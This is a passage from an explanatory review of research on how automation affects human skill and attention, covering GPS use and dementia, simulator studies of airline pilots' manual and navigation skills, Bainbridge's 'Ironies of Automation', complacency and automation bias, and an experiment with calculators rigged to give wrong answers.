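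The contrast with bus drivers suggests that the lower rate has something to do with finding new routes, not just with driving for a living. But the study can't show that navigating protected anyone. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it just as likely that people with better spatial skills do well in these jobs and can withstand more brain damage before symptoms appear. According to BMJ Group's *Alzheimer’s disease deaths lowest among taxi and ambulance drivers* (2024), the researchers considered whether people prone to Alzheimer's avoid or leave such work. They thought this unlikely because symptoms usually begin after working age, but a difference in spatial ability could exist decades before any symptoms.

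The size of the gap also calls for caution, because Alzheimer's is mainly a disease of old age and so causes a smaller share of deaths in any occupation whose members tend to die younger of something else. The researchers called their findings "hypothesis generating".

Even if navigating for a living protects people from Alzheimer's, that would not mean that using GPS for ordinary trips puts them at risk. Without GPS, most of its users would be finding their way to a dentist or a friend's new flat, not planning dozens of different routes through a city each day. The scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said it was premature to tell drivers to turn off their satnavs to prevent dementia. Death certificates list people's occupations but not whether they used GPS at work.

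## Which flying skills airline pilots keep and which they lose

Airline pilots are better subjects than GPS users for studying skill decay. Few drivers ever passed a navigation test, but airline pilots had to show that they could fly on instruments before carrying passengers. If they can't do it now, they have probably lost the skill. Since the 1990s, researchers have put working pilots in simulators, switched off the automation and measured what they could still do.

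### What each system takes over

A pilot flying by hand reads the instruments, decides whether to climb, turn or change speed, and moves the controls. At the same time, the pilot must keep track of the aircraft's position, remember what comes next and notice if an instrument fails. In a modern cockpit, several systems share this work.

| System | What it does | What the pilot no longer has to do |
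|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Moves the controls that steer the aircraft | Steer by hand |
| Autothrottle | Adjusts engine thrust | Set the thrust to hold a speed |
| Flight director | Works out the climb or turn needed and displays it as a steering cue | Work out from separate instruments which way to steer |
| Flight management computer | Stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg | Follow progress along the route, reset the navigation equipment, calculate distances, times and fuel |
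| Alerting system | Detects failures and often recommends a response | Spot and diagnose failures |

Pilots can switch off some of these systems and keep others on. With the autopilot off and the flight director on, a pilot steers by hand but only has to follow the flight director's cues. Flying on "raw data" means turning off the flight director too and working out what to do from basic readings such as airspeed, altitude and heading.

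The autopilot, autothrottle and flight director mainly replace the hand-eye skills of scanning the instruments and moving the controls. The flight management computer and alerting system mainly replace the cognitive skills of tracking position, recalling the next step and diagnosing faults.

Most of the simulator tests involve an instrument approach, in which radio beams guide the aircraft to the runway. One beam, the localiser, shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline, and another, the glide slope, shows whether it is too high or too low. A pilot who cannot see the runway in time has to climb away and follow a published route, a manoeuvre called a missed approach.

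### Flying a 747 by hand

The 16 pilots in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* all flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the past year. All said they had practised raw-data flying a lot in their early training. Eleven still flew at least sometimes with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever practised with both off.

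Stephen Casner and colleagues had pilots fly into Memphis, an airport most had never used, in a NASA simulator. A working 747 pilot played the copilot, carrying out tasks on request but giving no advice. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the edge of its scale. The table adds together the course, speed and altitude assignments that pilots missed.

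| Part of the flight | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5 of 144 (3%) | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
| Approach | Not tested | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | Not tested | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

Casner's team judged these skills "mostly intact". That fairly describes the arrival and approach, where the differences between conditions were not statistically significant, although 16 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate difference. On the approach, the few pilots who strayed from the beams noticed quickly and climbed away to try again. Many arrival errors involved speed, and they were at least as common with the autothrottle on. The researchers suspected that some pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle behaves without the autopilot.

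Pilots' skill at flying the missed approach is harder to call intact. On raw data, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director, and the odds of an error were nine times as high. The paper's table shows more errors on raw data, but its text attributes the higher number to the flight-director condition. The table is more likely to be right, since pilots flying on raw data had to set the thrust themselves and made more course and altitude errors in this part of the flight.

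### Keeping track of the flight without the computer

The pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer, using older equipment that receives signals from radio beacons on the ground. A pilot can enter the whole route into the computer before take-off, but when using beacons has to notice when the aircraft reaches each point and then set up the equipment for the next leg. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in this at the start of their careers, but none still practised it.

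Only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a navigation error. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so operating the equipment was not the main difficulty. The more serious errors came when pilots had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to begin the missed approach, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it.

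These counts make the problem look slightly more widespread than it was, because one mistake could lead to another. The four pilots who never set the course for the final approach were among the seven who misjudged the missed approach point.

Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work."

### When the instruments were wrong

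The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would normally have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail. When the altimeter and the heading indicator failed, the pilots could still find correct readings elsewhere in the cockpit. In the third failure, all the airspeed readings were wrong.

| Number of pilots (out of 16) who | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | False airspeed |
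|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or reached a stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed each problem, but noticing it did not always keep the aircraft safe. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked.

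When their airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had four to 13.

Practice with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help. The seven pilots who said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered such readings did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. Airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures that do not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. But with so few pilots, the study could have missed a real benefit.

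### Whether these pilots had lost a skill

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they had to infer a decline from the pilots' strong early training, lack of recent practice and poor results. The inference is quite persuasive for navigation. The pilots had spent about 73 per cent of their flying hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, but they had also flown nearly 5,000 hours on average without one, and it is hard to believe that they navigated this badly throughout that time.

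The inference that pilots lost a skill they once had is weaker for instrument failures. Three of the 16 pilots did not report considerable early training in puzzling instrument readings, so some of them may never have learned to handle such failures. Even those who had trained may never have been good at it, since few pilots see a false altimeter reading often enough to become skilled.

The two kinds of skill are also difficult to compare. The pilots made more serious errors in navigation than in steering, but navigating by beacon into an unfamiliar airport with an unhelpful copilot may be harder. To show that cognitive skills had declined more, the researchers would need to know how often similar pilots made these errors when they navigated by beacon every day. The paper has no such figures, nor any navigation scores from a group that had kept flying without the computer. The best evidence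 that cognitive skills decline more comes from the 1971 experiment, which tested the same people before and after four months without flying.

The researchers thought that pilots might keep their navigation skills by following what the computer was doing, as airlines expect them to. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (*r* = 0.76). These correlations are imprecise because there were only 16 pilots, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.09 to 0.83 for navigation errors and from 0.42 to 0.91 for stall warnings.

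Casner's team suggests that pilots whose minds habitually wander get less mental practice while the automation is on, and so lose more skill. But the correlations cannot distinguish skill decay from lapses of attention during the test. Someone whose mind wanders could make more mistakes without having lost any skill, and pilots who were tired or uninterested in the experiment might have both let their minds wander and flown badly.

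### Whether recent practice matters more than experience

Casner's study provided little evidence on how much practice hand-eye skills need, because nearly all its pilots had stopped flying on raw data. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) compared pilots who had flown different amounts by hand. The work led to a journal article, *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010).

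The thesis covers 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. The main analyses include 46 to 50 of them. The pilots had between 500 and 17,900 hours of experience. In the previous month, each had flown zero to ten approaches with the autopilot off from an early stage, and the average was three.

Right after passing their annual licence check, the pilots flew one more approach in the simulator. Ebbatson made it difficult by shutting down one engine, adding a crosswind, and taking away the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director. The cloud was too low to see the runway, so the pilots had to fly a missed approach on the remaining engine. An examiner rated 78 per cent of them as flying to a desirable standard and 22 per cent to a tolerable one.

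Ebbatson also measured how closely the aircraft followed the intended path and how much the pilots moved the controls. The control movements matter because a heavy jet responds slowly, so a struggling pilot can hold the path almost as well as a skilled one by working the controls much harder. In an earlier test, pilots used less control effort as their training progressed.

Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept their airspeed steadier on the approach. The correlation with variation in airspeed was *r* = −0.44 (confidence interval about −0.65 to −0.16), which accounts for about 19 per cent of the differences between pilots on this measure. Total flying hours were not significantly related to any measure of performance. Hours in older, less automated aircraft were related to some control movements, but not to how accurately the pilots flew.

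Ebbatson concluded that recent practice mattered more than long-term experience and had more significant correlations with performance. The second finding depends on the choice of statistical test. The reported probabilities show that Ebbatson used one-tailed tests for recent practice, looking only for a benefit, and stricter two-tailed tests for long-term hand flying. With two-tailed tests for both, recent practice has five significant correlations instead of 12, while long-term hand flying still has six. The thesis has 74 measures of performance, so chance alone would produce about four.

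The airspeed result is still the most convincing of these because it concerns the flight, not just the pilot's movements. But it could reflect selection. Ebbatson notes that pilots differ in how willing they are to turn off the autopilot, and the best hand-flyers may be the most willing. *Training for Automation and the Assessment of Manual Flying Skills* (2009), a conference summary of the research, recommends following individual pilots over time to learn what makes their skills decline.

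### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

Ebbatson predicted that the effect would be larger among long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested this in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* by comparing long-haul captains with short-haul first officers, who rank below captains. The airline selected pilots at random and scheduled the test as part of their normal duties, so the sample was not made up of confident volunteers, though volunteers replaced two captains who fell ill.

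| | Long-haul captains (27) | Short-haul first officers (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average total flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Strayed outside licence limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The autopilot failed during the simulated flight, and the pilots had to complete an approach and landing on raw data. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours as the first officers but flew much less accurately. The effect sizes (*r*) for average error were between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the beam and the statistical test. A randomly chosen captain would have a larger error than a randomly chosen first officer about 96 per cent of the time.

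Most captains still flew acceptably, though less precisely than the first officers. Their largest drift to the right of the centreline averaged 0.65 "dots" on the cockpit display, compared with 0.30 for the first officers. The licence limit is one dot. The gap was very large compared with the usual differences between pilots.

Haslbeck and colleagues chose two groups that differed as much as possible, so recent practice was only one of several differences. The captains were 20 years older and flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. The captains' last two training sessions had also concentrated more on command decisions, while the first officers had practised flying by hand.

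*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, separates some of these influences. They tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, made up of captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. The type of fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately. If rank, and the age that usually comes with it, had explained the earlier result, short-haul captains would have flown poorly too. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on the same type of aircraft or years since flight school.

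This is the best evidence that hand-eye skills become less precise without regular use. Ebbatson had already predicted this, and the pilots were selected at random, so keen hand-flyers could not volunteer in greater numbers. Long-haul and short-haul pilots still differ in their schedules and usually in their aircraft, so the comparison is not a randomised trial. It also cannot separate the effect of the autopilot from that of making fewer landings. Even without an autopilot, a long-haul pilot would get plenty of practice at cruising but still land only a few times a month.

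*Stirring the Pot* examines how pilots in the same four kinds of group moved the sidestick, the small lever that steers an Airbus. Those who mostly moved it along one axis at a time stayed closer to the ideal path. The paper also linked skill to recent practice, especially in long-haul fleets.

Some of the error in such tests may come from the simulator. Gontar, Thoma and Haslbeck had 11 first officers each fly ten approaches by hand in a simulator that did not move. The pilots became clearly more accurate over the ten approaches and found the task less demanding. They were flying regularly at work, so they were probably adapting to the simulator more than recovering a lost skill. Testing pilots on a single approach could therefore make them look rustier than they would be in a real aircraft, although this should matter less in the moving simulators that Ebbatson and Haslbeck used.

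### Pilots who thought they could still do it

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported a worse result from 30 US airline pilots. Without a briefing, they flew five manoeuvres on raw data: a take-off, an engine failure during take-off, a holding pattern, an instrument approach and a missed approach. A check pilot graded each from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the pilot met the standard for an airline transport licence.

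The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre. Pilots scored highest on take-offs, at 3.2, and lowest on holding, at less than 2.4. They almost never fly a hold on raw data in ordinary flying. Holding also requires a lot of planning, since the pilot has to work out how to enter an oval circuit, time each leg and allow for the wind. The low grade could therefore come from lack of practice, the mental demands of the task, or both.

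All 30 pilots must have met the licence standard once, which gives this study a rough baseline. But candidates for a licence test know what is coming and prepare for it, while these pilots did neither. Some of them might have fallen below the standard in a surprise test even the day after they qualified.

Every pilot in Gillen's survey agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data. Yet 79 per cent also agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined. In Ebbatson's study, 77 per cent thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills. So most pilots seem to know they are out of practice, but they may underestimate how much it affects them.

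Unlike Haslbeck's team, Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of widebody aircraft, who usually fly long routes, and pilots of narrowbody aircraft, who take off and land far more often. With 12 widebody and 18 narrowbody pilots, the comparison had only about a 74 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, and could easily have missed a smaller one. Gillen's five-point grades were also a much coarser measure than a simulator's continuous record of the flight path. Gillen suggests that the widebody pilots' greater experience of older aircraft may have offset the narrowbody pilots' more recent practice. If so, long-term experience matters more than Ebbatson or Haslbeck found.

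### Why the results on hand-eye skills differ

Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots mostly keep their hand-eye skills, while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that these skills erode. Much of the difference comes from how they measured errors. Casner's team recorded an error on the approach only when the needle reached the edge of its scale. Haslbeck's team used a tighter limit of one dot and also measured the average error throughout the approach. A pilot who wavered by half a dot all the way down would have a perfect score in the first study and a poor one in the second.

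The two conclusions are therefore mostly compatible. Experienced pilots who have not practised recently can usually keep an airliner within broad limits, but they fly it less smoothly and have less margin when something else goes wrong. Casner and colleagues accept that these skills show some "rustiness". The low grades in Gillen's study are harder to reconcile with this, although the surprise test and the choice of manoeuvres probably explain some of the difference.

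In 1995, Veillette tested pilots of two versions of the same jet, one with traditional instruments and the other with a highly automated cockpit. According to Ebbatson, the pilots of the automated version followed the required path less accurately. This study comes closer than most of the others to testing the effect of automation itself, because both groups flew the same basic aircraft. But Veillette did not record how much each pilot had recently flown by hand, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

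Hand-eye and cognitive skills also overlap. In Ebbatson's results, speed control had the clearest link with recent practice. A large jet loses speed slowly and its engines take time to respond, so a pilot has to anticipate changes instead of just reacting to the instruments. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they relied on a mental model of how the aircraft would behave. Part of what pilots lose when they seldom fly by hand may be this ability to think ahead.

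Almost all the evidence in these studies about how airline pilots perform purely cognitive tasks, such as navigating by beacon or diagnosing a false reading, comes from Casner's 16 pilots. Ebbatson and Haslbeck did not test these tasks separately. The widespread belief that automation harms pilots' thinking more than their manual skills therefore has less evidence from modern cockpits than the finding that their flying becomes less precise.

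### How much practice pilots need

None of these studies measured how fast an individual pilot's skills fade, but later writers have still given a rate. Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025) proposes a training programme based on a forgetting curve, in which skill after *t* months without practice equals the starting level multiplied by *e*^(−λ*t*). λ sets how fast the skill fades, and for cognitive skills Leonidov bases it on a 30 per cent decline over four months, a figure the paper credits to Casner and colleagues.

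They could not have found such a decline, because they tested each pilot only once. In their paper, 30 per cent is roughly the share of the variation in navigation errors that wandering thoughts accounted for, and four months is the gap in the 1971 experiment. Leonidov may have combined the two. Nobody had measured the 30 per cent decline, but an airline that scheduled its training by Leonidov's formula would be relying on it. With that decline, the formula implies that a pilot falls to 80 per cent of the starting level, the lowest that Leonidov considers acceptable, after about two and a half months.

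The faulty heading indicator was the hardest of the three failures to diagnose, and only nine of the 16 pilots got it right. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) wrongly describes it as the easiest.

The studies offer some guidance on what pilots should practise. Casner's team thinks that flying by hand with the flight director on is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, because the pilot only has to follow its cue. For navigation and diagnosis, they suggest more practice in flight or in training, perhaps on inexpensive computer-based simulators. They also suggest that pilots check more actively what the automation is doing, though they doubt that people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest giving long-haul crews extra manual training or letting them fly some short routes as well.

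Pilots whom Ebbatson interviewed described practising manual flying on ordinary flights as a "catch 22", because turning off the automation adds to their workload and makes it easier to stray outside the airline's limits, but leaving it on lets their skills fade. Many airlines also monitor flight data, so a pilot who flies an untidy approach while practising may have to explain it afterwards.

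## Watching a machine work: wandering attention and missed errors

The 16 airline pilots who had trouble navigating without a flight computer also made mistakes at a much easier job. For part of the same sessions, they acted as the monitoring pilot, who watches while the other pilot flies. One of the monitoring pilot's duties is to call out as the aircraft approaches each assigned altitude. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, found that the pilots missed 35 of the 142 callouts due, or 25 per cent, and only one pilot missed none.

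Airline pilots make these callouts on every flight, so these were lapses of attention rather than skill decay, though the two can look alike to an observer.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of why people fail when they supervise machines is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers may automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

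Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, but they get little practice while it runs. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. A once-experienced operator who has since only watched may have become inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also worried that the operators of the time were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

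Bainbridge also described two problems that can affect operators whose skills are intact. The first is that an operator who has to respond suddenly to an alarm has no up-to-date mental picture of what the plant is doing and must act on very little information. Someone controlling the plant by hand has this picture, but it takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

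Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. People also have difficulty checking a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

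Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also said that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a system that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control it. She called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

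*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument but reports no experiment. Later researchers have tested parts of that argument, including where people's attention goes when a machine is working well.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 Boeing 747 pilots to fly an arrival into New York in a simulator. The pilots could let the computer manage the whole descent, or decide when to descend and enter each altitude and speed themselves. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task, about the flight more generally (such as planning ahead), or about something else. The pilots gave 144 answers in total.

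| When the experimenter asked | Task at hand | Flight more generally | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automation in use (120 answers) | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Less automation in use (24 answers) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Pilot meeting the altitude and speed targets (116 answers) | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Pilot missing a target (28 answers) | 50% | 43% | 7% |

Supporters of cockpit automation have long said that it frees pilots to think ahead, and these pilots did think ahead more when they used more of it. Their minds wandered when the flight was going well, and no more often at higher levels of automation than at lower ones. Pilots who were operating the equipment when asked reported unrelated thoughts in 2 per cent of answers, compared with 25 per cent for those who were not.

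The comparison between levels of automation is weak, because only 24 answers came from the lower level and the pilots chose which level to use. Even the lower level steered the aircraft along its route, so the experiment doesn't show what pilots think about when they fly by hand. But if pilots' minds wander because the automation is working well, making it more reliable could make the problem worse, as the researchers pointed out.

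In the 2015 study, pilots did not get worse at callouts over periods of watching that averaged 16.5 minutes, although laboratory studies usually find most of the decline in performance within the first 15. The pilots never watched for long without a break, because they also had to talk to air traffic control, help the other pilot and operate equipment. These duties seem to have caused some of the missed callouts. Pilots made 82 per cent of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42 per cent (11 of 26) when they were also doing something else.

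The monitoring pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight in 36 per cent of their answers. During arrivals, when altitude assignments come almost back to back, pilots who next reported being on task had made 91 per cent of their callouts, compared with 68 per cent for those who reported unrelated thoughts. The pattern reversed during the approach to the airport, where pilots who were on task had made 70 per cent and those with unrelated thoughts 92 per cent, though the 92 per cent figure comes from only 13 callouts.

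Casner and Schooler attribute the reversal to the longer gaps between altitudes on the approach, which let pilots save their daydreaming for times when no callout was due. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because although 84 per cent of unrelated thoughts on the approach came during gaps, so did 74 per cent of all the questions. Over both phases, pilots reported mind wandering in 43 per cent of answers during gaps and 31 per cent when a callout was coming up, so they seem to have had some control over it, but not enough to stop it before callouts.

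Comparing the two roles gives the clearest evidence that the lapses were not a matter of skill. When the automation was doing most of the flying, both pilots were in effect supervising it, and they spent similar amounts of time on other duties. Yet the same people reported unrelated thoughts in 21 per cent of answers when they were the pilot flying and 41 per cent when they were the pilot monitoring. They had the same skills in both roles, so the difference probably arose because they felt less responsible for the flight when monitoring.

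### Taking over after a failure

Someone who has been watching a machine may also do badly when they have to take over the task. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, to help them with it. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide what to do.

The slower decisions came with lower situation awareness, the knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. The researchers thought awareness most likely fell because people had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively following the system. The generation effect found with multiplication problems may apply here too, because a person can watch a machine choose without taking in the information they would need to make the choice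 themselves.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation took over later stages of the task, such as choosing an action as well as gathering information, or if it left the person less control at any stage. The results are given as Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means that scores rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that they fell with every step up.

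| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| How hard people felt they were working | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The analysis used only the order of the results, so it can't show how large these effects were.

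The trade-off was much steeper in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but that average comes from only two of the six experiments of this kind in the analysis, so the finding is promising rather than established. If it is right, designers worried about failures should leave people some of the decisions rather than just let them watch.

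Laboratory experiments leave little time for a skill to decay, so decay is unlikely to explain why people did worse after a failure. But most of the experiments used students, who had to learn the task first. Those who worked with less automation got more practice doing it by hand, which may explain part of their advantage. Some of the harm could therefore come from never having learned the skill fully. The three experiments with experts, who already had the skills, showed no sign of a different trade-off, but three are too few to rule one out.

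Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and behave in ways that nobody can work out from their parts. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from those studies. This is a reasonable objection to using the average taus to design a control room. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that people can do worse after a failure without having lost a skill, because one well-run experiment could establish that.

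Earlier research on cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises has also produced mixed findings, according to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (2025). Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but others did not. Studies also disagreed about whether supervising the car takes as much mental effort as driving it.

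### Complacency, and whether it is a fault

Researchers often call it complacency when people check a reliable machine too little and miss its mistakes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A person with nothing to do but watch the machine is less likely to become complacent. This fits the callouts pilots missed while busy with other duties.

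The review also found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not get rid of it. This fits the idea that complacency comes from how people divide their attention rather than from lack of skill, since even a skilled pilot can't look in two places at once. Experience may even make complacency worse, because an expert has seen the machine work correctly thousands of times. The monitoring pilots in the 2015 study were at least as likely to report unrelated thoughts at the start of a flight segment as later on. Casner and Schooler suggest that the pilots, unlike novices in a laboratory, already knew how rarely anything would need their attention.

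The same review connects complacency with automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for information themselves. They may fail to act because the machine did not alert them, or do something wrong because they followed its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems, with attention central to both. They found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either.

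One objection is that "complacency" makes a sensible decision sound like a character flaw. Suppose checking an answer takes ten seconds, the machine is wrong once in 1,000 answers, and each missed mistake takes an hour to fix. Checking all 1,000 answers would take 10,000 seconds and save 3,600, so it is sensible never to check, even though that means missing every mistake. To show that people are complacent, a researcher has to show that they checked less often than they should have, not just that they missed mistakes.

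Some psychologists explain mind wandering in a similar way. In the accounts Casner and Schooler describe, people judge how often a task will need them and move their attention to something that seems more worthwhile. This fits the pilots fairly well, but they missed callouts that were part of their job while an experimenter sat behind them, and it is hard to see what they gained.

The calculation also depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does. If the one missed mistake took 100 hours to put right, checking would save 360,000 seconds and be well worth doing. In a cockpit, the passengers would suffer much of the harm, while the pilot does all the tedious checking. Checking rarely can therefore be a reasonable response to a reliable machine and still be unsafe. If so, telling people to be more careful is unlikely to help much, because they have correctly learned that the machine is nearly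 always right.

### Calculators that gave wrong answers

Calculators are very reliable, so researchers who want to see whether people check their answers have to make them go wrong. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave American university students an on-screen calculator secretly programmed to give wrong answers to certain problems. They chose errors like those caused by pressing a wrong key or using the wrong method, mistakes that are much more common than a faulty calculator.

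In the first experiment, the calculator inflated the answers to two of six problems by 15 per cent. One asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. The other asked for the cost of one credit hour when 12 cost $6,766, and it showed $648 instead of about $564. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they either entered the calculation again or ignored the screen and gave the correct answer.

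So few did this that the researchers raised the error to 120 per cent, which made the grandmother 114 years old. They also added two problems on which the calculator's answer broke a basic rule. It gave a negative number for −9 × −7 and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. In a third experiment, good performers could win a $5 gift card. For each problem, the table shows how many of the students who used the calculator became suspicious.

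| Problem | Experiment 1 (15% error) | Experiment 2 (120% error) | Experiment 3 (120% error, with prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's age | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Cost per credit hour | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | Not asked | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | Not asked | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Even when the errors were very large, most students did not react to the wrong cost, and about four in ten did not react to the wrong age. These figures may slightly understate how many noticed, since a student could have doubted an answer and entered it anyway. But when the researchers invited comments at the end, only 4 of 120 students in the first experiment, 47 of 120 in the second and 54 of 122 in the third said they had suspected the calculator.

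The prize seems to have made students try harder, because those in the third experiment scored better on a test of number skills, but it did not make them significantly more suspicious. Making the calculator wait four seconds before showing an answer, so that students had time to estimate it themselves, had no clear effect in the first experiment. Putting the problem in everyday terms helped in the second and third. A problem about a grandmother gives students a reason to reject 114 that simply subtracting 1942 from 1994 does not.

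Students with better number skills were more likely to notice the errors in all three experiments. In the first two, students who scored 4.5 points higher on the 28-question skills test, about one standard deviation, had roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the odds of becoming suspicious about the age or the cost. But students with better skills were just as likely as others to use the calculator.

This makes it harder to separate attention from skill. Someone whose arithmetic has faded will be worse at both calculating and checking, though the experiments can't show whether this had happened to the students. Weak arithmetic doesn't fully explain the low rates of suspicion, because most adults who can subtract one year from another know that 114 is an unlikely age if they stop to think about it.

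The students also had good reason to trust the calculator, since they had probably never seen one make a mistake. This makes the experiments a little unfair as evidence that people are careless about faulty calculators. They are a fairer test of whether people would catch their own slips, which happen often enough to make a quick check worthwhile.

### Telling lost attention from lost skill

A researcher can separate inattention from lost skill by warning people that the machine is about to fail, giving them time to work out what is going on, and testing them again. People who had only been inattentive should now do well, while those whose skill has decayed, or who never had it, should still do badly. It would be even better to give the warning and the extra time separately, because people who need only the warning were not looking, while those who also need several minutes were missing the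 up-to-date picture that Bainbridge described.

People have had more practice by the second test, so their scores could improve even if the warning did nothing. To allow for this, the researcher could warn a randomly chosen half of the group before the first test and compare their scores with those of the others.

None of the experiments on pilots, calculators or takeover described so far did all of this. The test of navigation without a flight computer did part of it, because the pilots knew the computer was off and that they had to navigate themselves. Fifteen of the 16 still made an error, which suggests that a warning alone was not enough. In the same study, the instruments failed without warning, so those results could reflect surprise as well as lost skill. So could the results of Gillen's surprise test, where a second attempt after a briefing would have shown how much of the shortfall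 came from being unprepared.

LaCour and colleagues usefully measured students' number skills separately from whether they noticed the calculator's errors, but did not warn any group that the calculator might be wrong. If nearly all the students in a warned group had caught the errors, that would have shown that the unwarned students who missed them had the skill but were not using it.

The nearest thing to a successful test of this kind is a 2006 study by Casner, which *Thoughts in Flight* describes. Earlier work had found that pilots using advanced navigation equipment were less aware of where they were. Casner found that even a perfunctory conversation about where they were and where they were going reversed this effect. A brief conversation can't restore a lost skill, so these pilots must still have been able to keep track of their position.

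## Air crashes blamed on lost flying skills

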